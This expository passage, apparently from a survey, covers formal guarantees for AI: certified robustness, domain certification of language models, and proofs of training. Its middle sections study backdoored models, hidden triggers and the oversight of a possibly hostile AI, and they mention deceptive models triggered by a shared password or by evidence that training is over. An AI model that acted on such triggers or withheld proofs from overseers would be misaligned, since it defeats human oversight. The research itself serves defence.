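Melo and colleagues argue that AI developers can start from components that provably have a property, combine them in ways that preserve it, and so build an unlimited number of models that have it. Their simplest design adds a filter to a model. If a judge function rejects the model's output, the filter replaces it with a fixed output that the function accepts. The whole system then satisfies the judge function on every input, as long as the model always finishes running. The hard part is writing a judge function that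 captures what people want.

The developer also has to find a model that is both capable and verifiably acceptable. No theorem establishes how much capability is lost by requiring verifiability, and the most thorough evidence comes from small image classifiers.

### Interval bounds

The way to cover many inputs at once with the least computation is to send ranges through the network instead of single numbers. This is called interval bound propagation, and it is the method in Agarwal's experiment. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b), where a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3.

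1. The smallest value of 2a − b comes from the smallest a and the largest b: 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.
2. The largest comes from the largest a and the smallest b: 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

This proves that the output is at least 0.5 for each of the infinitely many inputs in the range. The result becomes an input range for the next layer. The whole calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

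The method is sound because the true output always lies inside the calculated range, but that range can be far too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. If x lies between 0 and 1, each term does too, and interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. It therefore cannot certify even that the output is at least −0.5.

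If the verifier cuts the range of x into ten equal pieces, the calculated range on each piece runs only from −0.1 to 0.1, and the verifier can issue the certificate. But cutting each of 20 inputs into ten pieces would make 10^20 boxes to check. Leading tools such as α,β-CROWN use tighter bounds that account for some of the dependence between neurons, and they usually split on whether a neuron is on or off. With unlimited time they can settle any question of this kind, but in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network.

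### Training networks to be certifiable

Most of this research uses one narrow specification, which requires a classifier to label a test image correctly however an adversary changes its pixels, as long as each pixel changes by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network meets this specification.

Ordinary training does not reward a network for being easy to certify. For example, the network w × ReLU(x) − w × ReLU(x), with a positive weight w, outputs 0 for any w, so ordinary training does not change w. The calculated range runs from −w to w, so a training loss that includes the top of the range will push w towards 0. At w = 0, the range is exact and the network still computes the same function.

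For each training image, certified training calculates the lowest score that the ranges allow for the correct label and the highest score they allow for each other label. It then trains the whole network to classify the image correctly even with those scores. Adversarial training instead uses the worst altered image that an attack can find. The loss on that image is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, whereas the ranges give an upper bound. The best recent methods combine the two approaches.

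Oddly, the loosest bounds work best in training. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to their smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise than tighter bounds.

An early method trained the verifier along with the classifier. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, used a second network to output numbers called multipliers, which can tighten a bound. To see how, write u and v for the two terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and treat them as free variables between 0 and 1. The aim is to find an upper bound on u − v. Now add

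p(u − ReLU(x)) + q(v − ReLU(x)).

In a real run of the network both brackets are zero, so the addition changes nothing. The largest value of the total over all u, v and x is therefore a valid upper bound for any multipliers p and q.

| p | q | Total | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | u − v | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5u − 0.5v | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A badly trained verifier gives a loose bound but never a false one, whereas a verifier's mistakes in a prover-verifier game let false claims through. Learning the multipliers helped modestly. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, it lowered the proven limit on the error rate to 4.4%, from 5.0% with all multipliers at zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dvijotham and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of about 27% at ε = 0.03. They knew of no earlier network with a certified accuracy above zero on these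 photographs.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report the best recent results for standard ReLU networks. They first train a teacher against attacks, then train a student to imitate the teacher while keeping its own ranges tight. De Palma used a related method, including on reduced images from the ImageNet collection.

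| Images | ε | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Student's ordinary accuracy | Student's certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% | Melis and colleagues |
| handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 94.0% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.7% | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
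| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% | Melis and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.6% | 14.1% | De Palma |

On digits, certification barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the student loses 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Its proofs cover 35.8% of images, which is close to the most possible, since a strong set of attacks fails on only 36.7%. The same attacks fail on 42.0% of images for the teacher, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each. An overseer that demanded proofs would reject the teacher, even though it is more accurate and probably more robust than the student.

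Progress has been slow. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about this ε has risen from 27% in 2018 to 36% in 2026, or to 40% with SortNet, an architecture that limits how far any change to the input can move the output. The networks are also tiny by current standards. The ones trained for certification in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) have 166,406 parameters for digits and 416,506 for CIFAR-10.

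Even a certified accuracy of 100% would cover only small changes to images that people have already labelled. For a new photograph, a verifier can prove that small changes will not alter the network's answer, but it cannot prove that the answer is right.

### Proofs that use what a network has learned

Interval bounds are calculated the same way for every network. A proof can be shorter if it draws on how a particular network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) that they had trained to find the largest number in a short list.

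There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this amounts to a very long proof. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies of different lengths and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network's mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave a tighter bound on accuracy.

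The main obstacle was unexplained noise in the weights. A short proof has to assume that each deviation reduces accuracy as much as possible, and these worst cases add up. One response is to use heuristic arguments, which estimate the combined effect without proving a bound. The proofs also cover only average accuracy on lists of a fixed length.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, obtained proofs for inputs of every size by choosing an architecture that makes such proofs possible. The task is to read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and determine whether one person is an ancestor of another. An existing language model with 7 billion parameters reads each sentence, and a small trained block combines the facts.

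The block stores three bits for every ordered pair of mentions of people. In each loop, it turns on a bit for the pair (i, j) if some third mention k passes one learned test on (i, k) and another on (k, j). Bits never turn off, and turning one on can only make the tests easier to pass. The block's behaviour therefore reduces to a finite table, and two computations on this table cover every input:

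- **No false yes.** If X is not an ancestor of Y, the people in the statements are either descendants of X or not, and Y is not. Every such set of statements maps onto one small template that contains just these two kinds of people. Any bit that turns on in the real case also turns on in the template, so if the block answers no on the template, it answers no in all these cases.
- **No false no.** If X is an ancestor of Y, a chain of statements connects them. Other statements can only turn on more bits, so it is enough to check chains. If the block can always join the two halves of a chain, it needs about log₂ L loops, plus a constant, for a chain of L statements. For 1,000 statements log₂ L is about 10.

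All 23 blocks that learned the task in training passed both checks, and Lean also checked the proofs for nine of them. The checks rejected all five blocks that had failed to learn. One of these needed two loops for every statement in a chain, which was too slow for the number of loops allowed in use. A test without that limit would have missed the fault, because the block answered 3,000 random test cases correctly when it had unlimited loops.

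The proofs assume that nobody in the statements is their own ancestor, that the question names two different people, and that the block receives correct input. The language model misread 2 of 24,192 test sentences, and the proofs do not cover the consequences of such errors.

On this task the checkable design did not reduce accuracy. After training on at most 16 statements, the block correctly answered every test question with up to 1,000 statements, where the language model alone was right 44% of the time. The version with bits correctly answered only 34.6% of questions about family stories written by crowd workers, in which the language model often misreads relationships. A version that weighs uncertain readings and uses the answers to learn how to read the stories reached 64.6%, but the proofs do not apply to it.

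### Keeping a language model on its subject

A company that deploys a medical chatbot may want a guarantee that no prompt can make it help with tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) defines such a guarantee as an upper bound ε on the probability that the system produces each forbidden response y, whatever the prompt x.

Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that has learned only from text on the permitted subject. Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main language model gives response y to prompt x, and let G(y) be the guide's probability for y. The guide does not receive the prompt. The system draws a response of N tokens from the main model and releases it only if

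L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where k is a threshold that the developer sets. If the response fails, the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. If y fails the test, the system never releases it.
2. If y passes, each try produces it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y).
3. With T tries, the probability of releasing y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

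The prompt does not appear in this last expression, so no jailbreak can raise the bound. Suppose k = 5, T = 1, and the guide assigns each of the 20 tokens in a response about tax fraud a probability of 2^−10. The bound is then 2^100 × 2^−200 = 2^−100, or about 10^−30. For a 20-token medical answer whose tokens each have a guide probability of 2^−3, the bound is 2^40, which is above 1 and so does not restrict the answer.

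The guarantee limits each forbidden response separately, so the chance of getting some forbidden response can be much higher. Emde and colleagues suggest ε = 10^−9 for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. Such a service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any one forbidden response would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average. But a million different ways of explaining tax fraud could together appear up to 300,000 times a year. They acknowledge that adding up the bounds for all forbidden responses is infeasible. They also compute ε from a finite sample of forbidden responses, so a response outside the sample may have a higher bound.

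They tested VALID on Llama-3-8B, with a guide of 184 million parameters, and measured how often the system still answered medical questions correctly. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRISM, which replaces that guide with a language model of about a billion parameters that already has general knowledge. The new guide is trained on examples of both permitted and forbidden responses. The version of PRISM that did best on this test uses the guide as a classifier.

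| Method | No certificate | ε = 10^−5 | ε = 10^−10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% | Emde and colleagues |
| VALID, repeated | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM, classifier version | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% | Zhang and colleagues |

The two sets of results for VALID differ greatly, possibly because the papers used different samples of forbidden responses. The certificate is only as strong as the bound for the worst response in the sample. PRISM's result suggests that a certificate of this kind need not reduce accuracy much.

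It is much easier to certify that a model stays on topic than that its answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested the guides on convincing explanations of false medical claims. The classifier scored a true answer above a false one about 92% of the time, whereas it scored a medical answer above an off-topic chat more than 99% of the time. Neither method takes the question into account. In an example from Emde and colleagues, "Once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax reports, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower.

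### Controllers, and the size of system each method has reached

Engineers want to prove that a controller for keeping a robot upright will return the robot to its target position from any starting point in some region. They can do this with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the robot moves. For example, if the controller halves the robot's tilt x at every step, V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the tilt approaches zero.

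For more complicated systems, V is hard to find by hand. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained the controller together with a network that serves as V. A solver searched for states in which V did not fall, and training continued on those states until the solver proved that none remained in the region. They used the method for problems such as steering a wheeled vehicle along a path. The proof holds however training found V, but only if the mathematical model of the robot is accurate.

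| Method | What the certificate covers | Size reached |
|---|---|---|
| certified training | every small change to a given image | seven-layer networks, images of 64 × 64 pixels |
| compact proofs | average accuracy on lists of fixed length | small transformers that find the largest number |
| Mohsenvand's checks | every set of statements without cycles, if the input bits are correct | a block with three bits per pair of mentions |
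| VALID and PRISM | each sampled forbidden response, for every prompt | a language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Lyapunov functions | every starting state in a region | systems with a few variables, such as a vehicle's position and heading |

VALID and PRISM can handle such a large model because their proofs depend only on the release rule, not on the model's weights. The bound would still hold if a developer swapped in a different language model, even one that deliberately gives bad medical advice.

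## Ruling out hidden triggers with help from an untrusted model

When nobody can write a formal specification of good behaviour, an overseer may still have a trusted reference that shows it by example. Suppose a hospital trusts its senior doctors to decide which scans need urgent attention, but they are too busy to read every scan, so it uses a model that copies their decisions. An average-case guarantee allows the model to be wrong on a scan that matters, as long as it agrees with the doctors on almost all the others.

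A hidden flaw of this kind is a backdoor, and the input that sets it off, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in the earlier example, is its trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that some backdoors are impossible to detect by inspecting the model, unless the inspector can break standard cryptography. But an overseer that can't find a backdoor in advance could still recognise the trigger when it arrives, or get a safe answer despite the backdoor.

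### The backdoor-defence game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem of recognising a trigger into a game involving functions that answer yes or no.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
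3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and must differ on x*.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must work out which. It can read the function's full description.

The attacker must choose f before the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose instead that the attacker could choose f afterwards, and that each function in the class answers yes to exactly one input. The attacker could then choose an f that answers yes to the trigger and an f* that answers yes to some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that answers yes to one random input, along with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

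A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. It labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it was given and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. It repeats this with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote, and rejects if the result differs from the function's answer. Each sample is small enough to usually miss every point where f and f* differ. With d = 100 and ε = 10^−6, a sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender errs at most about 0.15% of the time. Rarer flaws are easier to catch because a function with such an isolated exception is unusual for its class. For a network with a VC dimension of a trillion, however, the flaw would have to affect far fewer than one input in a trillion to meet this condition.

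Defenders with realistic computing power do less well. Christiano and colleagues proved that such defenders can defend any class of functions they can learn efficiently, but not the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially every function that a computer can evaluate quickly. The negative result depends on cryptographic assumptions under which a circuit can conceal how it works.

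Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose every tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and ε is 2^−40.

1. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two answers depend on at most a + b bits. Every input that shares those bits with the trigger also gets different answers from f and f*.
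2. At least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of inputs share them, so a + b must be at least 40, and one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more.
3. A random input reaches such a deep leaf in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2^−20, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*.

The defender can reject any input that reaches depth 20, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar defences, which examine how a function reached its answer, could work against deceptive models. They find defences based on learning less satisfying, since a similar learning process may have produced the deception. But there are few examples of defences that don't rely on learning. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, calls it a central challenge to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable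 but not efficiently learnable.

### Adding an untrusted AI

In a variant of the game, the overseer has a trusted reference and a powerful AI that may be hostile. Let G be a class of yes-or-no functions on n bits, each with an n²-bit description from which a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time.

1. Nature picks a reference g from G and a random trigger x*. The overseer knows neither.
2. The AI picks the function f that the overseer will deploy, also from G.
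3. Before deployment, the overseer can query g on n³ inputs, read f's description and question the AI.
4. After deployment, the overseer can no longer query g. It must accept or flag each new input, perhaps after a short exchange with the AI.

If f equals g and the AI is honest throughout, the overseer may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f(x*) differs from g(x*), the overseer must flag x*. The class G is "verifiably acceptable" if a polynomial-time overseer can meet both requirements with probability above 98%. The term here describes a class of functions, not a single model.

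The theorem states that every such class is verifiably acceptable once n is large enough. The same holds with any other fixed power of n in place of n², so the theorem covers the circuits that ARC's defender could not handle. Queries to g alone would not have been enough. In ARC's hard case, f* already gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger, so querying g on other inputs adds nothing.

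The overseer proceeds as follows:

- Before deployment, it queries g on n³ random inputs. Let B be the set of functions in G that match g on all of them. The AI must state the size of B and prove it interactively.
- On each new input x, the AI must prove that at least 99% of the functions in B give the same answer as f. The overseer flags x if the AI fails to do so, or if any earlier proof failed.

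### Why the procedure works

1. Suppose a function h disagrees with g on at least 1/n of all inputs. It matches g on all n³ random inputs with probability at most (1 − 1/n)^(n³), which is at most e^(−n²).
2. G contains at most 2^(n²) functions. The probability that any function this bad gets into B is therefore at most 2^(n²) × e^(−n²) = (2/e)^(n²), which is tiny.
3. Otherwise, every function in B disagrees with g on less than 1/n of inputs. On a random input, the average share of B that disagrees with g is then also below 1/n.
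4. By Markov's inequality, more than 1% of B can disagree with g on at most a fraction (1/n)/(1/100) = 100/n of inputs. If n is at least 10,000, this is at most 1% of inputs.
5. If f equals g, an honest AI can supply the proof on all the other inputs, so the overseer flags at most 1%.
6. The trigger is random and B does not depend on f. With probability at least 99%, therefore, at most 1% of B disagrees with g at x*. If f is wrong there, at most 1% of B agrees with f, and the AI would have to prove a false claim.

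The AI has to prove the exact size of B, because understating it would make cheating easy. If B had a million members and the AI could convince us it had 10,000, then 10,000 functions that agreed with f would look like all of B instead of 1%. The theorem IP = PSPACE makes this proof possible, because a computer could count B with little memory by going through the descriptions one at a time, testing each on the recorded inputs and keeping a running total.

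### Proving that a set is large

On each new input, the AI has to show that many members of B agree with f. The overseer can check this with a protocol by Goldwasser and Sipser, described in UIC's course notes *Lecture 20* (2025). The protocol uses a hash function, which assigns every description to one of M buckets.

1. The overseer picks a random hash function and a random bucket, and sends both to the AI.
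2. The AI replies with a member of the set that falls in this bucket, if there is one.
3. The overseer checks that the function falls in the bucket, matches g on the recorded inputs and agrees with f on x.

A larger set fills more buckets. A set with pM members fills at most pM of the M buckets, so the chosen bucket contains a member with probability at most p. This probability is at least the sum of each member's probability of being in the chosen bucket, minus the sum of each pair's probability of both being there. The first sum is p. The second is at most p²/2 because the hash functions behave randomly enough on any two descriptions. The AI can therefore answer with probability at least p − p²/2.

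Suppose B has 1,024 members and there are 1,024 buckets. If 99% of B agrees with f, the AI can answer at least about half the time. If only 1% agrees, it can answer less than 1% of the time, however powerful it is. Over 20 rounds, an honest AI gives at least three valid answers more than 99.9% of the time, while a dishonest one does so at most about 0.1% of the time. The same percentages apply when B is astronomically large.

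The protocol also works when the difference in size is smaller. Two non-isomorphic graphs have twice as many relabelled copies between them as two isomorphic graphs, and the protocol can use this difference to tell the two cases apart with probability at least two thirds, according to slides from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc).

Here the overseer does not have to hide its coin flips, unlike the verifier that secretly shuffles one of two graphs. It can even send them all to the AI before deployment, because the trigger is already fixed by then. After that, the AI needs only one message to prove its claim about each input.

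### How large n has to be

With n = 10, the overseer queries g on 1,000 inputs, and G has up to 2^100 functions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs gets into B with probability at most 0.9^1000, or about 1.7 × 10^−46. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of about 2 × 10^−16 that any such function gets in, so this part of the argument already works. (The example only illustrates the arithmetic, since there are just 1,024 possible inputs and the overseer could query nearly all of them.)

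The limit on false flags is much weaker. For n = 10, the bound 100/n equals 10, which is uninformative because the share can never exceed 1. The bound falls to 1% only at n = 10,000, where the overseer needs a trillion answers from the reference, more than any group of doctors could provide.

The 99% threshold is stricter than it has to be. If the AI had to prove only that 75% of B agrees with f, the bound would be 4/n, which reaches 1% at n = 400. The overseer would then need 64 million answers. To check one function that the AI names in a proof, the overseer would also have to run that function on all 64 million recorded inputs.

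### What the theorem assumes

The trigger must be random. Suppose the reference answers yes to a single input z and no to everything else, and the AI supplies a function that always answers no. The overseer's queries will almost certainly miss z. If G contains every function with a single yes, nearly all of B will answer no at z, and the AI can prove this. A random trigger would almost never be z, but a hostile AI would choose z. Better proofs would not help, because only the reference's answer at z reveals the exception. A theorem that let the AI choose the trigger would have to exclude references like this one.

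A random trigger is plausible if, for example, two AI systems agree on a random password as a signal to misbehave. But a deceptive model is more likely to respond to something meaningful, such as evidence that training is over. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their game fails as an analogy for deception in this respect.

The honest AI also needs an impractical amount of computing power. Even at n = 10, counting B directly means going through about 10^30 descriptions, and finding a member in a given bucket may take a similar search. The proof is therefore not doubly efficient. A real AI might supply a perfect copy of the reference and still be unable to prove anything about B. The overseer would then flag every input.

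As long as the overseer uses the model, it depends on the AI for proofs. A hostile AI is unlikely to get the trigger accepted, but it can stop providing proofs at any time. The hospital would then have to send every scan back to the doctors.

Finally, the reference must have a short description and follow it exactly. Human values may be too complicated for this, but a rule that only forbids catastrophes might be simple enough. Even with a simple rule, if tired doctors give a few careless answers among 64 million, perhaps no function in G will match them all. B would then be empty, and the overseer would have nothing to compare f with.

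The researcher who proposed the theorem hopes to let the AI choose the trigger, avoid the extremely hard computations, and end the AI's involvement once the model is in use. Extending the result to several triggers may be easy. The theorem would still need to assume a short description, because the overseer needs some reason to expect the reference's answers on a sample to reveal its answers elsewhere.

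### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to recognise the trigger, so their methods require neither a random trigger nor a powerful AI. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 38 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 70, and asks for 38 + 70, which is 8, and 45 − 70, which is 75. The user then asks for 8 + 75 and gets the right answer, 83, without ever asking for 38 + 45. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely.

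A malicious program could be wrong on every sum that includes 38, so each question put to it has to look like an ordinary random input. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this when the correct label is close to a linear function of n measurements and every input in some region is equally likely. For an input x*, they pick two other points on a straight line with it, so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input. They query the suspect model on both points and extend the line through its two answers to estimate the label at x*. They repeat this several times and take the median of the estimates.

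The number of queries does not grow with n. The method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n of them. However, the method can multiply small errors by up to 20n. With n = 100, the model's ordinary answers must usually be accurate to within 1/2,000 for the corrected answer to be accurate to within 1.

Another method works when the labels are close to a weighted sum of a few heavy parities. The user runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model to find the parities, then estimates their weights from independent examples. The attacker's choices have almost no influence on the resulting model.

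These methods guarantee that the user gets essentially the same answers as they would from a clean model, which the attacker had no part in making. The clean model may still be wrong on x*, but the attacker cannot cause that error.

| Approach | Who picks the trigger | What the defender uses | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's game | chance | the function's description | classes that are efficient to learn, and small decision trees on uniform inputs |
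| theorem with an untrusted AI | chance | the description, queries to a reference, the AI's proofs | all functions with short descriptions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | the attacker | queries to the model, sometimes labelled examples | labels close to linear, polynomial or made of heavy parities |

The user can easily test whether the suspect model is accurate on average, but will usually have to assume that the labels have the required structure, which may be false. For example, a doctor's judgement of a scan is unlikely to be a linear function of its pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real models.

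Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that, for models that write text, a defender can sometimes correct answers without being able to detect attacks. If each question has one right answer, a defender who can correct answers can also detect attacks by checking whether the corrected answer differs from the model's. This check fails when many answers are valid, because the model's answer may differ from the corrected one and still be right. They construct a task where correction needs only about √K examples for a model trained on K, while detection is impossible even with far more than K. They assume an honest trainer, so the result covers malicious inputs but not backdoors that the trainer planted.

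The undetectable backdoors also require more control than some attackers have. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those labels can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule behind the trigger was simple, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, both did no better than chance. The defender needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some with the trigger, and these may be hard to get before an attack.

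Developers could also try to remove a flaw by distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of the old one (the teacher). Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* calls this a mildly to moderately promising way to remove misalignment, partly because distillation costs much less than the original training. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested whether backdoors survive distillation in three families of language models, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. In the Llama and Gemma families, comparison models learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students, so the backdoored teacher added little. In the Qwen family, which had the smallest student, the teacher was essential. A developer who does not know the trigger would be unlikely to include it in 5% of prompts, so these results do not show how often a backdoor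 would survive distillation on ordinary data.

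## What a certificate would have to state

A specification is the exact statement that a certificate proves. A checker can confirm the proof, but people have to judge whether the statement is worth proving. Some programs have been verified against specifications that require almost nothing, and a certificate for an AI model could prove an equally weak statement.

Suppose a company trains a model to design DNA sequences for medicines and sends the designs to a machine that makes them. A regulator could demand proof of any of these statements:

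| Statement | What could still go wrong | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained the model as it declared | The declared training produced a harmful model | a design, not yet built |
| Each step in the model's argument for a sequence has a valid justification | The argument misreads the question | a working system that makes mistakes |
| The sequence stays within set limits in a mathematical model of the world | The mathematical model or the limits leave something out | possible for some well-understood systems |
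| The model is not deceptive, or does not resist correction | Little, if the definition is right | no agreed formal definition |

The statements lower in the table would tell the regulator more about safety, but they are also harder to write down exactly.

### Proofs of training

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if training it took more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Regulators have to rely on the developer's own count. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check that count. The design uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the developer can keep its model's architecture secret.

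1. Before training, the developer publishes cryptographic fingerprints of its data, its starting weights and a description of the training procedure.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor trusts also takes fingerprints of the messages between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent results for a run that never happened.
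3. The auditor picks a step and some entries in its results at random. The developer reruns the step and proves that these entries match the fingerprints and that the arithmetic is correct.

Each proof also includes a running total of the computation so far, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit it declared at the start. The developer could make similar commitments about its data, such as a limit on the share of examples that a public classifier flags.

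The auditor samples 4,605 entries at a time. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the sample misses them all with probability 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the sample misses them all more than 99% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of a large training run, whereas an earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. The scheme's overhead is lower mainly because it checks sampled results instead of repeating the whole computation inside the proof. Most of the remaining overhead comes from making the processors give exactly the same result every time. They normally don't, because rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers.

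Nobody has built the system. Its designers list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a network with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems proved training steps for larger networks, but only after replacing the processors' rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic, so the computation they proved differed slightly from the one that ran. The design also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows initial training and shapes much of a model's behaviour.

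Even a flawless proof of training would show only that the developer followed its recipe, and nobody can yet tell from a recipe whether the resulting model will be deceptive. Proofs of training are better suited to enforcing an agreement that limits computing power, because they certify the quantity that the agreement limits.

### Checking each step of an argument

The regulator might instead ask the model to explain why a sequence is safe, and then check the explanation. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that does this for arguments in ordinary language. One language model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each of which lists what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem to justify it. Other models then judge each change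 separately.

The main rule is that the justification must account for the whole change. Suppose an argument starts from x² = 3x, divides both sides by x and concludes that x = 3. The division is valid only if x is not 0, and 0 is another solution. A reader may miss this assumption in prose. In Theoria's format, "x is not 0" must appear as a separate claim, and a judge can see that nothing justifies it.

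Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on 185 expert problems from a cleaned version of Humanity's Last Exam. For comparison, they had Claude Opus rate its confidence in each answer as a whole, and accepted the 105 answers with the highest ratings.

| Method | Answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| accept everything | 185 | 83.8% |
| Theoria | 105 | 91.4% |
| highest confidence ratings | 105 | 92.4% |
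| accepted by both Theoria and the ratings | 77 | 96.1% |

Checking every step was therefore no more accurate than asking for an overall judgement, although the two methods made different mistakes. (Some of the nine certified answers that counted as wrong may have been right. A panel of four AI judges clearly sided with the answer key in only one of the nine cases.)

The step-by-step format did help judges catch hidden assumptions. In a separate test on 95 proofs, each with one planted error, the step-by-step judges caught 90 errors and a judge of the whole proof caught 79. Of the 32 hidden assumptions, they caught 29 and 20 respectively. Both caught 19 of the 20 arithmetic errors, which are equally visible in either format.

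These rates are not soundness errors. The judges are language models, and nobody had trained the answering model to fool them. Prover-verifier games suggest that such training would expose more of the judges' mistakes. Even a perfect judge of the steps would miss some errors. The argument may begin by misreading "at most" as "at least", or a word may gradually change its meaning. For example, an argument about a DNA sequence could start by using "harmless" to mean "does not infect human cells" and end by using it to mean "cannot hurt anyone", with no single step that looks wrong.

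### Limits on a modelled world

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend proof-carrying code from computer memory to physical actions. A drone or DNA-synthesis machine would contain secure hardware that blocks any action without a proof that it meets a formal specification. The AI that supplies the proof could be hostile, because even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". They would leave the specification to humans, with AI helping to make sure it is complete. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct".

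*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model.

Suppose an AI has to keep a chemical store below 50 °C. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees a minute with the cooling off, and never rises with it on. The AI reads the temperature once a minute and runs the cooling whenever the reading is 47 or more.

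1. If the reading is below 47, the temperature stays below 49 until the next reading.
2. If the reading is 47 or more, the cooling stops the temperature from rising further.
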